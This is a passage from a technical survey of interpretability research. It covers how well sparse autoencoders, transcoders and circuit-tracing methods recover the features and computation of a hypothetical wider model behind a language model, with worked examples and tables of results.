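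Rare features also have almost no effect on explained variance. Suppose each token activates 100 equally strong features in nearly perpendicular directions, so each feature accounts for about 1% of the activation vector's squared length. A feature that is active on one token in a million accounts for about one part in 100 million of the total across all tokens. A dictionary could miss 10,000 such features and lose only 0.01% of the explained variance, although each has its own neuron in the wider model. Bricken and colleagues raise a similar concern about loss recovered, because they expect each further gain to require more and more latents.

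### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers call the variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained "dark matter". In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoders with 73,728 latents miss 15% of the variance. This remainder would be compatible with the wider model if it consisted only of features that a wider dictionary would find, but it could also come from encoder mistakes, shrinkage, or structure that no sparse sum of directions describes.

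One way to investigate the reconstruction error is to predict it from the activation vector with a linear map. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and a linear map can predict this part if the strength can be read linearly from the activation vector. Errors from the encoder turning on the wrong latents are harder to predict this way. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that a linear map could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. They also found that larger and smaller autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

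The predictable half of the error can arise even when no features are missing. For example, an autoencoder that returns every activation vector x 10% too short makes an error of exactly 0.1x, which is perfectly predictable. The other half is harder to reconcile with the idea that a wide enough dictionary will explain everything, though a better encoder might remove some of that error.

### The Arabic-script latent

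Bricken and colleagues examined a few latents in much more detail. One fires on text in Arabic script, which software can easily identify because the script has its own range of character codes. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires.

The latent is more selective when it fires strongly. Arabic script accounts for 25% of its weakest activations but 98% of those above 5. Bricken and colleagues saw inconsistent weak activations in many latents and suggest that these might mean a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the correct one.

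The latent also misses some Arabic text. Over 40 million tokens, its activity correlated at 0.74 with an automatic score for Arabic script. It failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired on all of them. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the latent fires only on the second, and another latent fires on the first.

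No single neuron responds to Arabic text the way the latent does. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 inputs that most activate each neuron, and only one neuron had any Arabic text among its 20, in a single example. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a coefficient of at least 0.1 in absolute value.

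To test whether the network uses this direction, the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model. The model became worse at predicting Arabic script and better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the latent at its highest observed value. The model would normally continue the count, but it instead generated text that matched their interpretation of the latent. As with the base64 latents, these effects are independent evidence that the network uses the direction.

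This is strong evidence that the network represents Arabic script along a direction that no neuron isolates. It is weaker evidence that the wider model has one neuron for Arabic script, because several latents respond to the script and a direction that combined two or three related features could pass the same tests. The researchers also chose this example, along with latents for DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew, because these contexts are easy to define.

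For a broader sample, one of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. A score above 8 meant that he found the unit quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

In another test, Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a language model used the explanation to predict which tokens the latent made more likely. Its predictions were correct 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Both comparisons left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were dead or fired on fewer than one token in a million.

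### Counterparts in a second network

If features come from the task of predicting text, a second network trained on the same data should represent many of the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained another one-layer model from a different random seed, then trained a dictionary on its activations. The Arabic-script latent's activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of its counterpart in the second dictionary. For the DNA, Hebrew and base64 latents, the correlations were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85.

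For each latent in the first dictionary, the researchers found the latent in the second whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two networks' neurons in the same way. Part of this difference may be because each latent had about eight times as many candidates as each neuron did.

Two latents with similar activity can still have different effects on some output tokens. The two Arabic-script latents raise the probability of the same Arabic tokens, but the correlation between their effects over the whole vocabulary is only 0.23. Most tokens in the vocabulary are unrelated to Arabic, and the latents' effects on them look like noise, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference. When they weighted each latent's activity by its effect on the token that actually came next, latents with similar activity usually had similar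 effects.

Finding a similar latent in a second network is evidence that the latent is not an accident of one training run. But both networks learned from the same text, and both dictionaries came from the same method, so the match could also come from structure in the text or from an error the method makes consistently, such as absorption.

### Changing only the autoencoder's seed

If the activations determine a single dictionary, training the autoencoder again from different random weights should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

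The Hungarian algorithm matched the latents one-to-one so that their total similarity was as high as possible, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

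Some of the latents that appeared in only one run were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but many latents that appeared in a single run also had good ones. One training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another would find.

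Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 latents per run, or about 100,000 in total, three times the width of a single dictionary. This could happen if the wider model has far more than 32,768 features and each run finds a different selection. If so, wider dictionaries should eventually overlap more, because they have room for a larger share of the features. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries, but these also include rarer features, which are harder to learn reliably.

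These results and the close matches between two different networks come from different measurements, which may be why they seem to conflict. Bricken and colleagues compared when latents fire, allowed several latents to have the same counterpart, and used a smaller dictionary with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose paired latents one to one and required each pair to have similar directions. They also found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty than with TopK autoencoders. They cite earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of latents reappeared.

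Training on more data can improve an autoencoder's directions even after its reconstruction is nearly as good as it will get. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one BatchTopK design, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million.

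The same paper summarizes work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and tend to fall within the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. The activations may therefore determine a plane, for example, but not which two directions within it are the right ones. Lan and colleagues found that dictionaries from different language models also span similar spaces. Both results make the instability weaker evidence against the idea that dictionaries capture real structure. The instability still counts against the claim that each latent is a neuron of the wider model, because that claim is about individual directions.

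Several methods try to make dictionaries more consistent. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders together and pushed them toward the same latents, which improved TopK autoencoders. Chen and colleagues' bias adjustment and Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder can also improve consistency, though the encoder worked on artificial data but not on Pythia-160M.

Agreement between training runs is useful evidence only if the runs could have produced different results. Two autoencoders trained to match could share the same mistake. Shared starting weights can have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this contributed to the matches another group found between autoencoders for neighboring layers.

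### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a test for learned features should give it a low score. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of the dictionary's latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them.

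Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at initialization, before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance;
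- the same randomized model with its trained token embeddings restored;
- a control that used the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores differed more clearly for the smallest models. Explained variance was also often similar between the two versions.

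The latents differed between the trained and randomized models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the randomized models it tended to stay low.

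Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that the scoring is at fault. "Fires on this token" is the easiest explanation to write and to check, so a dictionary full of single-token latents gets a high score. One commenter noted that all three example latents from a random network in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. Another would bet strongly that latents from a random network are qualitatively much worse, which is consistent with the entropy measurements. Heap and colleagues say that their result does not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained networks.

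A random network may have sparse features that an autoencoder can correctly recover. Suppose the network's input is x = Df, where f is a sparse list of feature values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives (WD)f, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse values. Heap and colleagues use this argument to explain how a random network could preserve sparse structure from the text, and their small experiments suggest that random layers may also make activations sparser. A clean latent for a word may therefore be a correctly recovered feature, but it is poor evidence that the network learned anything during training.

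Latents are more informative about what a network has learned when they track properties that are harder to read off the input. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. The effects of ablating and pinning the Arabic-script latent also distinguish a trained network from a random one, because a random network has no learned connection between a direction in its activations and Arabic text in its output.

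### Directions that stay near their random start

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the network. They noticed that an autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5% of training, while most of its dictionary directions were still close to their starting values. Its explained variance at the end of training was 0.86. They then trained three restricted versions. The first kept every dictionary direction fixed at a random value. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder's vectors and trained only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder.

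The table gives their results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. The probing columns show how accurately the best one or five latents identify a named property; guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers copy selected latent values from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

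| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder vectors frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Written explanations were also almost as accurate for the version whose directions were kept near their starting values (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders, and that high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

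The trained autoencoder did clearly better on some of these results, so "match" is too strong a word for them. With five latents, it scored 0.05 higher than the best restricted version and more than 0.12 higher than the version whose directions were kept near their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues tested 30 comparisons between trained and restricted autoencoders across two language models. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent, and in 20 for causal editing. In layer 19, all the BatchTopK versions scored about the same on causal editing, from 0.49 to 0.51.

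The version that keeps directions near their starting values is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any latent can reach a given feature's exact direction, but partial alignment with a feature is easy. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, explained variance fell to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68, while probing with one latent fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

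Both versions with restricted directions have a freely trained encoder, which determines when each latent fires. Probing and written explanations depend on this firing, so good scores on those tests need not come from random latents. The version with frozen encoder vectors is a stricter control for these tests. Only about 30% of its latents had explanations with an accuracy above 0.7. Its probing scores were lower than the trained autoencoder's but still well above chance, perhaps because some of the 73,728 random latents happen to fit each property.

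One could reply that groups of latents carry the meaning, so individual directions need not match features. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and change latents one at a time, and that even with five latents the best restricted version was only 3% to 8% behind. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders. For the wider model, this mainly means that a score supports a claim about learned directions only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a dictionary with restricted directions.

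### False discoveries among many latents

Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a given property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoffs, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the latents it selects.

The test used Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents and generated an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents but carry no additional information about the label. A classifier then predicted the label from all 1,024 variables, and each latent received the score

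Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the classifier's weight for the latent and β̃ⱼ its weight for the knockoff. If a latent tells the classifier nothing that the others do not, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the lowest threshold τ that satisfies

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

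The method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower. If its assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false selections on average.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined latents carry information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim does not follow, because the method should also reject a perfectly recovered feature that is unrelated to the task. For example, a feature for Arabic script would not be expected to predict whether a movie review is positive. A latent can also fail because another latent carries the same information. The knockoffs are based on a normal distribution of latent values, which weakens the guarantee because many latents are zero on most inputs. The method is useful for claims that particular latents are associated with sentiment,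 but it does not test whether they match features of the wider model.

### Practical tasks

A dictionary can do well on a practical task without recovering the network's features, or recover them and do badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) uses practical performance as alternative evidence because nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses. It tests whether latents improve the detection of named properties when data are scarce, unbalanced, wrongly labeled or different from the training data. Korznikov and colleagues cite its results among the evidence that autoencoders generalize poorly. But an ordinary probe learns from labels which direction best separates the examples, while even a perfect dictionary might represent "positive review" through hundreds of narrower features. The probe could therefore perform better even if the dictionary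 is correct. On the other hand, the dictionary with frozen random directions came within 0.03 of the trained one in probing with a single latent, so a latent can be useful without having the right direction.

### The checks compared

| Check | What it tests | Bearing on the wider-model claim |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, loss recovered | How much of the activations and their effect the latents preserve | Weak: wrong dictionaries can score well, and rare features hardly count |
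| Structure of the error | Whether the remainder could consist of missed features | Some, but shrinkage can look the same |
| Written explanations | Whether a latent fires on something describable | Weak: latents from random networks can score well |
| Ablation and pinning | Whether the network uses a latent's direction | Direct, but a mixture of features can pass |
| Counterpart in a second network | Whether a latent depends on one network's training | Some, but shared data and method can produce matches |
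| New autoencoder seed | Whether training returns the same directions | Direct: failure counts against treating one dictionary as the list of features |
| Random networks, restricted directions | How high a score can be without full learning | Indirect: they show how much the other scores are worth |
| Knockoffs | Whether latents are associated with a chosen label | None by itself |
| Practical tasks | Whether latents are useful | Little in either direction |

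## From the wider model's features to its computation

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may recover the wider model's neurons, but not the connections between them. In the wider model, each layer would compute its features from the previous layer's features. If the observed network approximates this model, it has to do the same computation with fewer neurons. This is harder than storing features, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to a mixture of features.

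### Computing with shared neurons

The absolute value of x equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network needs two neurons per feature to compute it if features don't share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this task, with inputs between −1 and 1. With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this arrangement. They then used 100 features of declining importance and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were common, but when they were rare enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and still approximated the absolute values.

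In one arrangement that the researchers traced, two features share a neuron unequally. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), and the network adds half of this value to the output for a and twice this value to the output for b. If a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron's value is 2. The output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b receives a false signal of 4. If a = 0 and b = −1, the output for b is correctly 1, and the output for a receives a false signal of only 0.25. A second neuron counters the large false signal by strongly inhibiting the output for b. This can push the output below zero, but a final ReLU sets it to zero.

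*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Hänni and colleagues, studies a task with many more outputs. For two on-or-off features, ReLU(a + b − 1) is their logical AND, which is 1 only when both are on. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and the wider layer would have a neuron for each. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

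Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to each neuron with probability 0.05, so about 25 neurons connect to both features in any given pair. If four features are on, the average readout for "1 and 2" is as follows.

| Features that are on | Correct answer | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| Four others | 0 | 0.015 |
| Feature 1 and three others | 0 | 0.15 |
| Features 1 and 2 and two others | 1 | 1.1 |

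A threshold of 1/2 separates the right answers from the wrong ones here, so 10,000 neurons can replace 499,500. However, these readouts are averages over the random connections, and some pairs will do worse. The false signal also grows with the number of active features. With 12 active, including feature 1 but not feature 2, the average readout would be 0.55, which is above the threshold.

For a fixed number of active features k and tolerance ε, Hänni and colleagues prove that a width on the order of log⁸N/ε² is enough for all pairs of N features. This width eventually grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is not a practical estimate. Using base-2 logarithms, Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸N is about 25 billion for a million features. At a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, about five times the number of pairs.

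That result also assumes that each input feature has its own axis. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer has to read them from overlapping directions, and the sufficient width rises to about √N/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The remaining errors can build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce errors in the feature values. They argue that a network of width about k²N^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors, can then approximate a sparse logical circuit of width N. For k = 20, the network is narrower than the circuit only when N exceeds 64 million.

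There is some evidence of such error correction in language models. Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence an experiment on GPT-2 in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a more recent study that reports error correction for specific features in large language models.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable even when its weights are random. A probe could therefore find a direction for "Korean and citation" that training did not create and no later layer uses. For this reason, they urge caution about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders play an active part in the network's computation.

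### What a layer can store and what it can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the width needed to store C features with the width needed to compute them. If only a few features are active at once, storing them can take as few as about log C neurons. Computing them takes at least about √(C log C) neurons when the features are ANDs of chosen pairs of inputs, in a chosen order. The paper also constructs a network that computes these ANDs exactly with about √C · log C neurons.

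The lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks. A list of one million ANDs has 1,000,000! possible orders, and the network's weights need about 18.5 million bits to specify which one it computes. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so n must be at least 4,300 if each weight holds one bit, or about 1,075 if each holds 16. By comparison, storing a million features takes a width on the order of 20. Allowing the network to make mistakes on a fixed share of inputs weakens the bound only slightly.

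The all-pairs construction does not break this limit, even though its outputs can far outnumber its weights. Shi and colleagues explain that when a network always computes every pair, its weights do not have to specify which pairs to compute. The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in a large family, so a single function can take fewer neurons. The bound also assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

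The exact construction allows two active inputs at a time. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the required width by about k · 2ᵏ · log N, and at k = 20 the factor k · 2ᵏ alone is about 21 million. The construction therefore gives little indication of the width a language model would need.

In this setting, a layer with 10,000 neurons can compute at most about 7.5 million chosen features, ignoring constants, while the number it can store grows exponentially with its width. The layer can also carry features that earlier layers computed, or contain readable combinations that arose by accident. The wider model that a layer stores may therefore be far larger than the one it computes, and even a perfect dictionary could list many features that play no part in the next step.

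In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) of Apollo Research consider whole networks instead of single logical operations. They describe how one large network could run many small ones on shared neurons, provided that only k of the small networks are active at once. The number of small networks that fit depends on how many weights the large network has, rather than how many neurons. Suppose each small network has 10 neurons per layer and a 10-dimensional residual stream, and the large one has 10,000 neurons per layer and a 2,500-dimensional residual stream. If each small network had its own neurons, at most 1,000 would fit. With shared neurons and k = 10, their formula gives about 25,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

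Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) later found in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that the original error calculations were wrong for networks with several layers. In their corrected construction, the main source of error is signals from active circuits leaking into circuits that should be inactive. The more basic limit, that the large network needs enough weights to specify all the small ones, does not depend on those calculations.

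The small networks in this construction can use any internal representation. One network might store a circle or a dense code in its own small subspace, which the large network would activate sparsely. A dictionary with one direction per latent could then miss the natural unit, which would be the whole small network.

### The dispute over compressed computation

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each sparse input. The network stored the inputs along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. For each input x, the target was x + ReLU(x). The residual stream already carried x, so the neurons seemed to have only ReLU(x) left to compute.

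The obvious solution is to give 50 functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They left open whether it was computation in superposition, because they suspected the solution might depend less on sparsity than expected.

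Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. Reading one input back from the residual stream therefore gives that input plus small amounts of the others. The target contains no such mixture, so the neurons have to cancel it as well as compute the ReLUs. Their actual task is

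y = ReLU(x) + Mx

Here x is the list of all 100 inputs, and the matrix M contains the corrections for these overlaps.

When the researchers set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without the term. The advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03. The directions that the neurons read from and wrote to lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space that M favors. Weights computed from M alone also beat the obvious solution but did not match the trained network, so the mechanism is only partly explained.

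Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, their network again learned only half of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar results.

A higher exponent favors small interference across many outputs over missing some functions completely. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but with fourth powers, the single error still adds 1 while the hundred small ones add only 0.01 in total.

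The trained network uses what Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call codewords. Each feature strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights approximately invert the input weights. To test this account, the researchers placed one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output was then the second feature in every pair they tried. The set of active neurons, rather than their exact values, therefore identifies the feature.

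They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. This version's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, while the obvious solution's was about 28 times. Codes that the researchers designed did about as well if the overlaps between sets were small. The network's outputs are systematically too low, which limits the false signals on inactive outputs. Some variation in the weights remains unexplained.

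This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, in a network where the wider model is known to have 100 neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have many layers and are trained on a different loss. The codewords resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction, but the task involves continuous values rather than logical ANDs.

### Recovering the computation with transcoders

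Braun and colleagues built their network to test a method that splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, and each input must need only a few of them. The tests used very small networks. On the toy model of superposition with 40 features and 10 neurons, the parts matched the known feature directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, though they were about 6% too short. On the 50-neuron network, the method found a part for each of the 100 functions.

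Transcoders, which researchers have applied to language models, are closer to sparse autoencoders. Instead of reproducing its own input, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, describe it as a wider, sparsely active replacement for the MLP layer:

z = ReLU(Eu + c)

ŷ = b + Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ

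As before, zⱼ and vⱼ are the value and direction of latent j; u is the input to the MLP block, and ŷ is the predicted output. Training reduces the error in ŷ while keeping most latents at zero. If it succeeds, the latents serve as the wider model's neurons, and E and the directions vⱼ serve as their connections.

These connections are easy to calculate. Suppose latent i in one layer writes along vᵢ, and latent j in a later layer reads along eⱼ, its row of E. The direct contribution of i to j is

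zᵢ(vᵢ · eⱼ)

The inner product is the same for every input, and only latent i's value, zᵢ, changes. If the inner product is 0.5, latent i adds 2 to latent j's input when zᵢ is 4, and 0.5 when zᵢ is 1. With ordinary autoencoders before and after an MLP block, the connection would pass through the block's original neurons. Because those neurons are nonlinear, the connection's strength would depend on everything else in the input.

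Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. They also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons. As with autoencoders, a stronger sparsity penalty generally makes the latents easier to interpret but the predictions less accurate.

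A transcoder's connections can differ from those of the wider model. Its directions still overlap, so vᵢ · eⱼ is usually nonzero even for unrelated latents. One such connection may have little effect, but two layers with 100,000 latents each have 10 billion connections between them. The wider model would have no interference, so someone reading its connections from a transcoder has to separate the meaningful ones from those caused by accidental overlap.

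### Assembling a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the input to one MLP block and helps predict the outputs of that block and all later ones. A latent in the first layer therefore has 18 output directions, while a latent in the last layer has one. If the network strengthens a feature over several layers, a single latent can represent the whole process, so the transcoder doesn't need a near-copy in each layer.

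Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two ways of using the result. One is a full replacement model, which substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output, so errors from early layers affect the inputs to later ones. According to a Knowledge Atlas summary of the work, the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts.

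Small errors in each layer could add up to a result like this. If replacing one layer left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, and the layers' effects were independent, replacing all 18 would leave it unchanged about 48% of the time. In practice, the errors may not be independent. Matching the top token is also a coarse test, since several tokens may be almost equally likely.

For a given prompt, a local replacement model adds an error term to each MLP output predicted by the transcoder, so that the total equals the original output. If the original output along some direction is 10 and the latents supply 7, the error term supplies the remaining 3. The final output is correct by construction, so it is not evidence that the latents are right. How much of the result depends on the error terms matters, because they are unexplained.

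The local model also keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. This makes the effects of latents on one another linear, so researchers can draw an attribution graph. The PyPI package *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of every active latent, error term and input token on the other latents and on the model's output. Researchers can follow the strongest connections from the prompt to the answer, then change a latent's value to test whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

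Such a graph describes the wider model's computation on one prompt, not the model's complete set of connections. It also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why.

### When the connections are wrong

A replacement model can predict every MLP output correctly and still have the wrong connections. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. Suppose the original network computes B from A in its first layer, then C from B in its second. A cross-layer latent that fires on A can write B into the first output and C directly into the second. Both outputs are correct, but the graph shows A causing C without going through B.

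The sparsity penalty can favor this mistake because the faithful version needs two active latents, one that responds to A and one that responds to B, while the shortcut needs only the first. This resembles absorption. Removing B from the original network also removes C, but C stays in the replacement, so an intervention would reveal the difference. The paper reports preliminary evidence of the problem in language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behavior.

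A clear circuit is not by itself evidence for a wider model either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats a case study from the cross-layer transcoder work using the language model's own neurons, and obtains similar results. Individual neurons tend to be harder to interpret than a dictionary's latents, but using them requires no replacement model and introduces no reconstruction error. If both methods give similar accounts of a behavior, those accounts do not depend on whether the network is simulating a larger one.

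### Training a sparse model from the start

Researchers could avoid recovery by training a network whose neurons already have single meanings. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by adding an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations, but the penalty raised the loss and eliminated the less important features. Bricken and colleagues found that sparse activations were not enough to give neurons single meanings in language models. In their one-neuron example, the loss is lower when the neuron fires for two of the four features than when it fires for one.

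The example follows a more general rule. If each feature determines the next token, a neuron that is either on or off lowers the cross-entropy loss by exactly its own entropy:

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Here q is how often the neuron fires. Without the neuron, the loss for four equally common features is ln 4, or 1.39. A neuron that fires a quarter of the time lowers the loss by 0.56, and one that fires half the time lowers it by 0.69, the maximum. A neuron devoted to a rare feature, present on one token in 1,000, lowers the loss by only 0.008, while one that fires for any group of features covering half of all tokens lowers it by nearly 90 times as much.

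This preference depends on the loss. If the same network predicts the four tokens with squared error, a neuron that fires for one feature and a neuron that fires for two both give an average error of 0.5. If A occurs 40% of the time and the others 20% each, a neuron that fires only for A gives a lower squared error (0.40) than one that fires for A and B (0.47), but the two give the same cross-entropy. Bricken and colleagues note that an autoencoder avoids this problem because its reconstruction loss is a squared error. But language models train on cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not make a language model fully monosemantic.

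In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried sparse weights instead of sparse activations. They trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and then isolated the circuits responsible for simple tasks. Many neurons in these circuits corresponded to recognizable concepts. Sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but reduced the models' capability. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

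In the one-neuron example, sparse weights can favor a neuron that fires only for A, even when cross-entropy alone does not. If each feature arrives on a separate input, that neuron needs one connection, while a neuron that fires for both A and B needs two. Limiting connections can therefore produce a neuron with a single meaning, but with a higher loss. The resulting network also has its own features and connections, which may differ from those of the wider model behind an existing language model.
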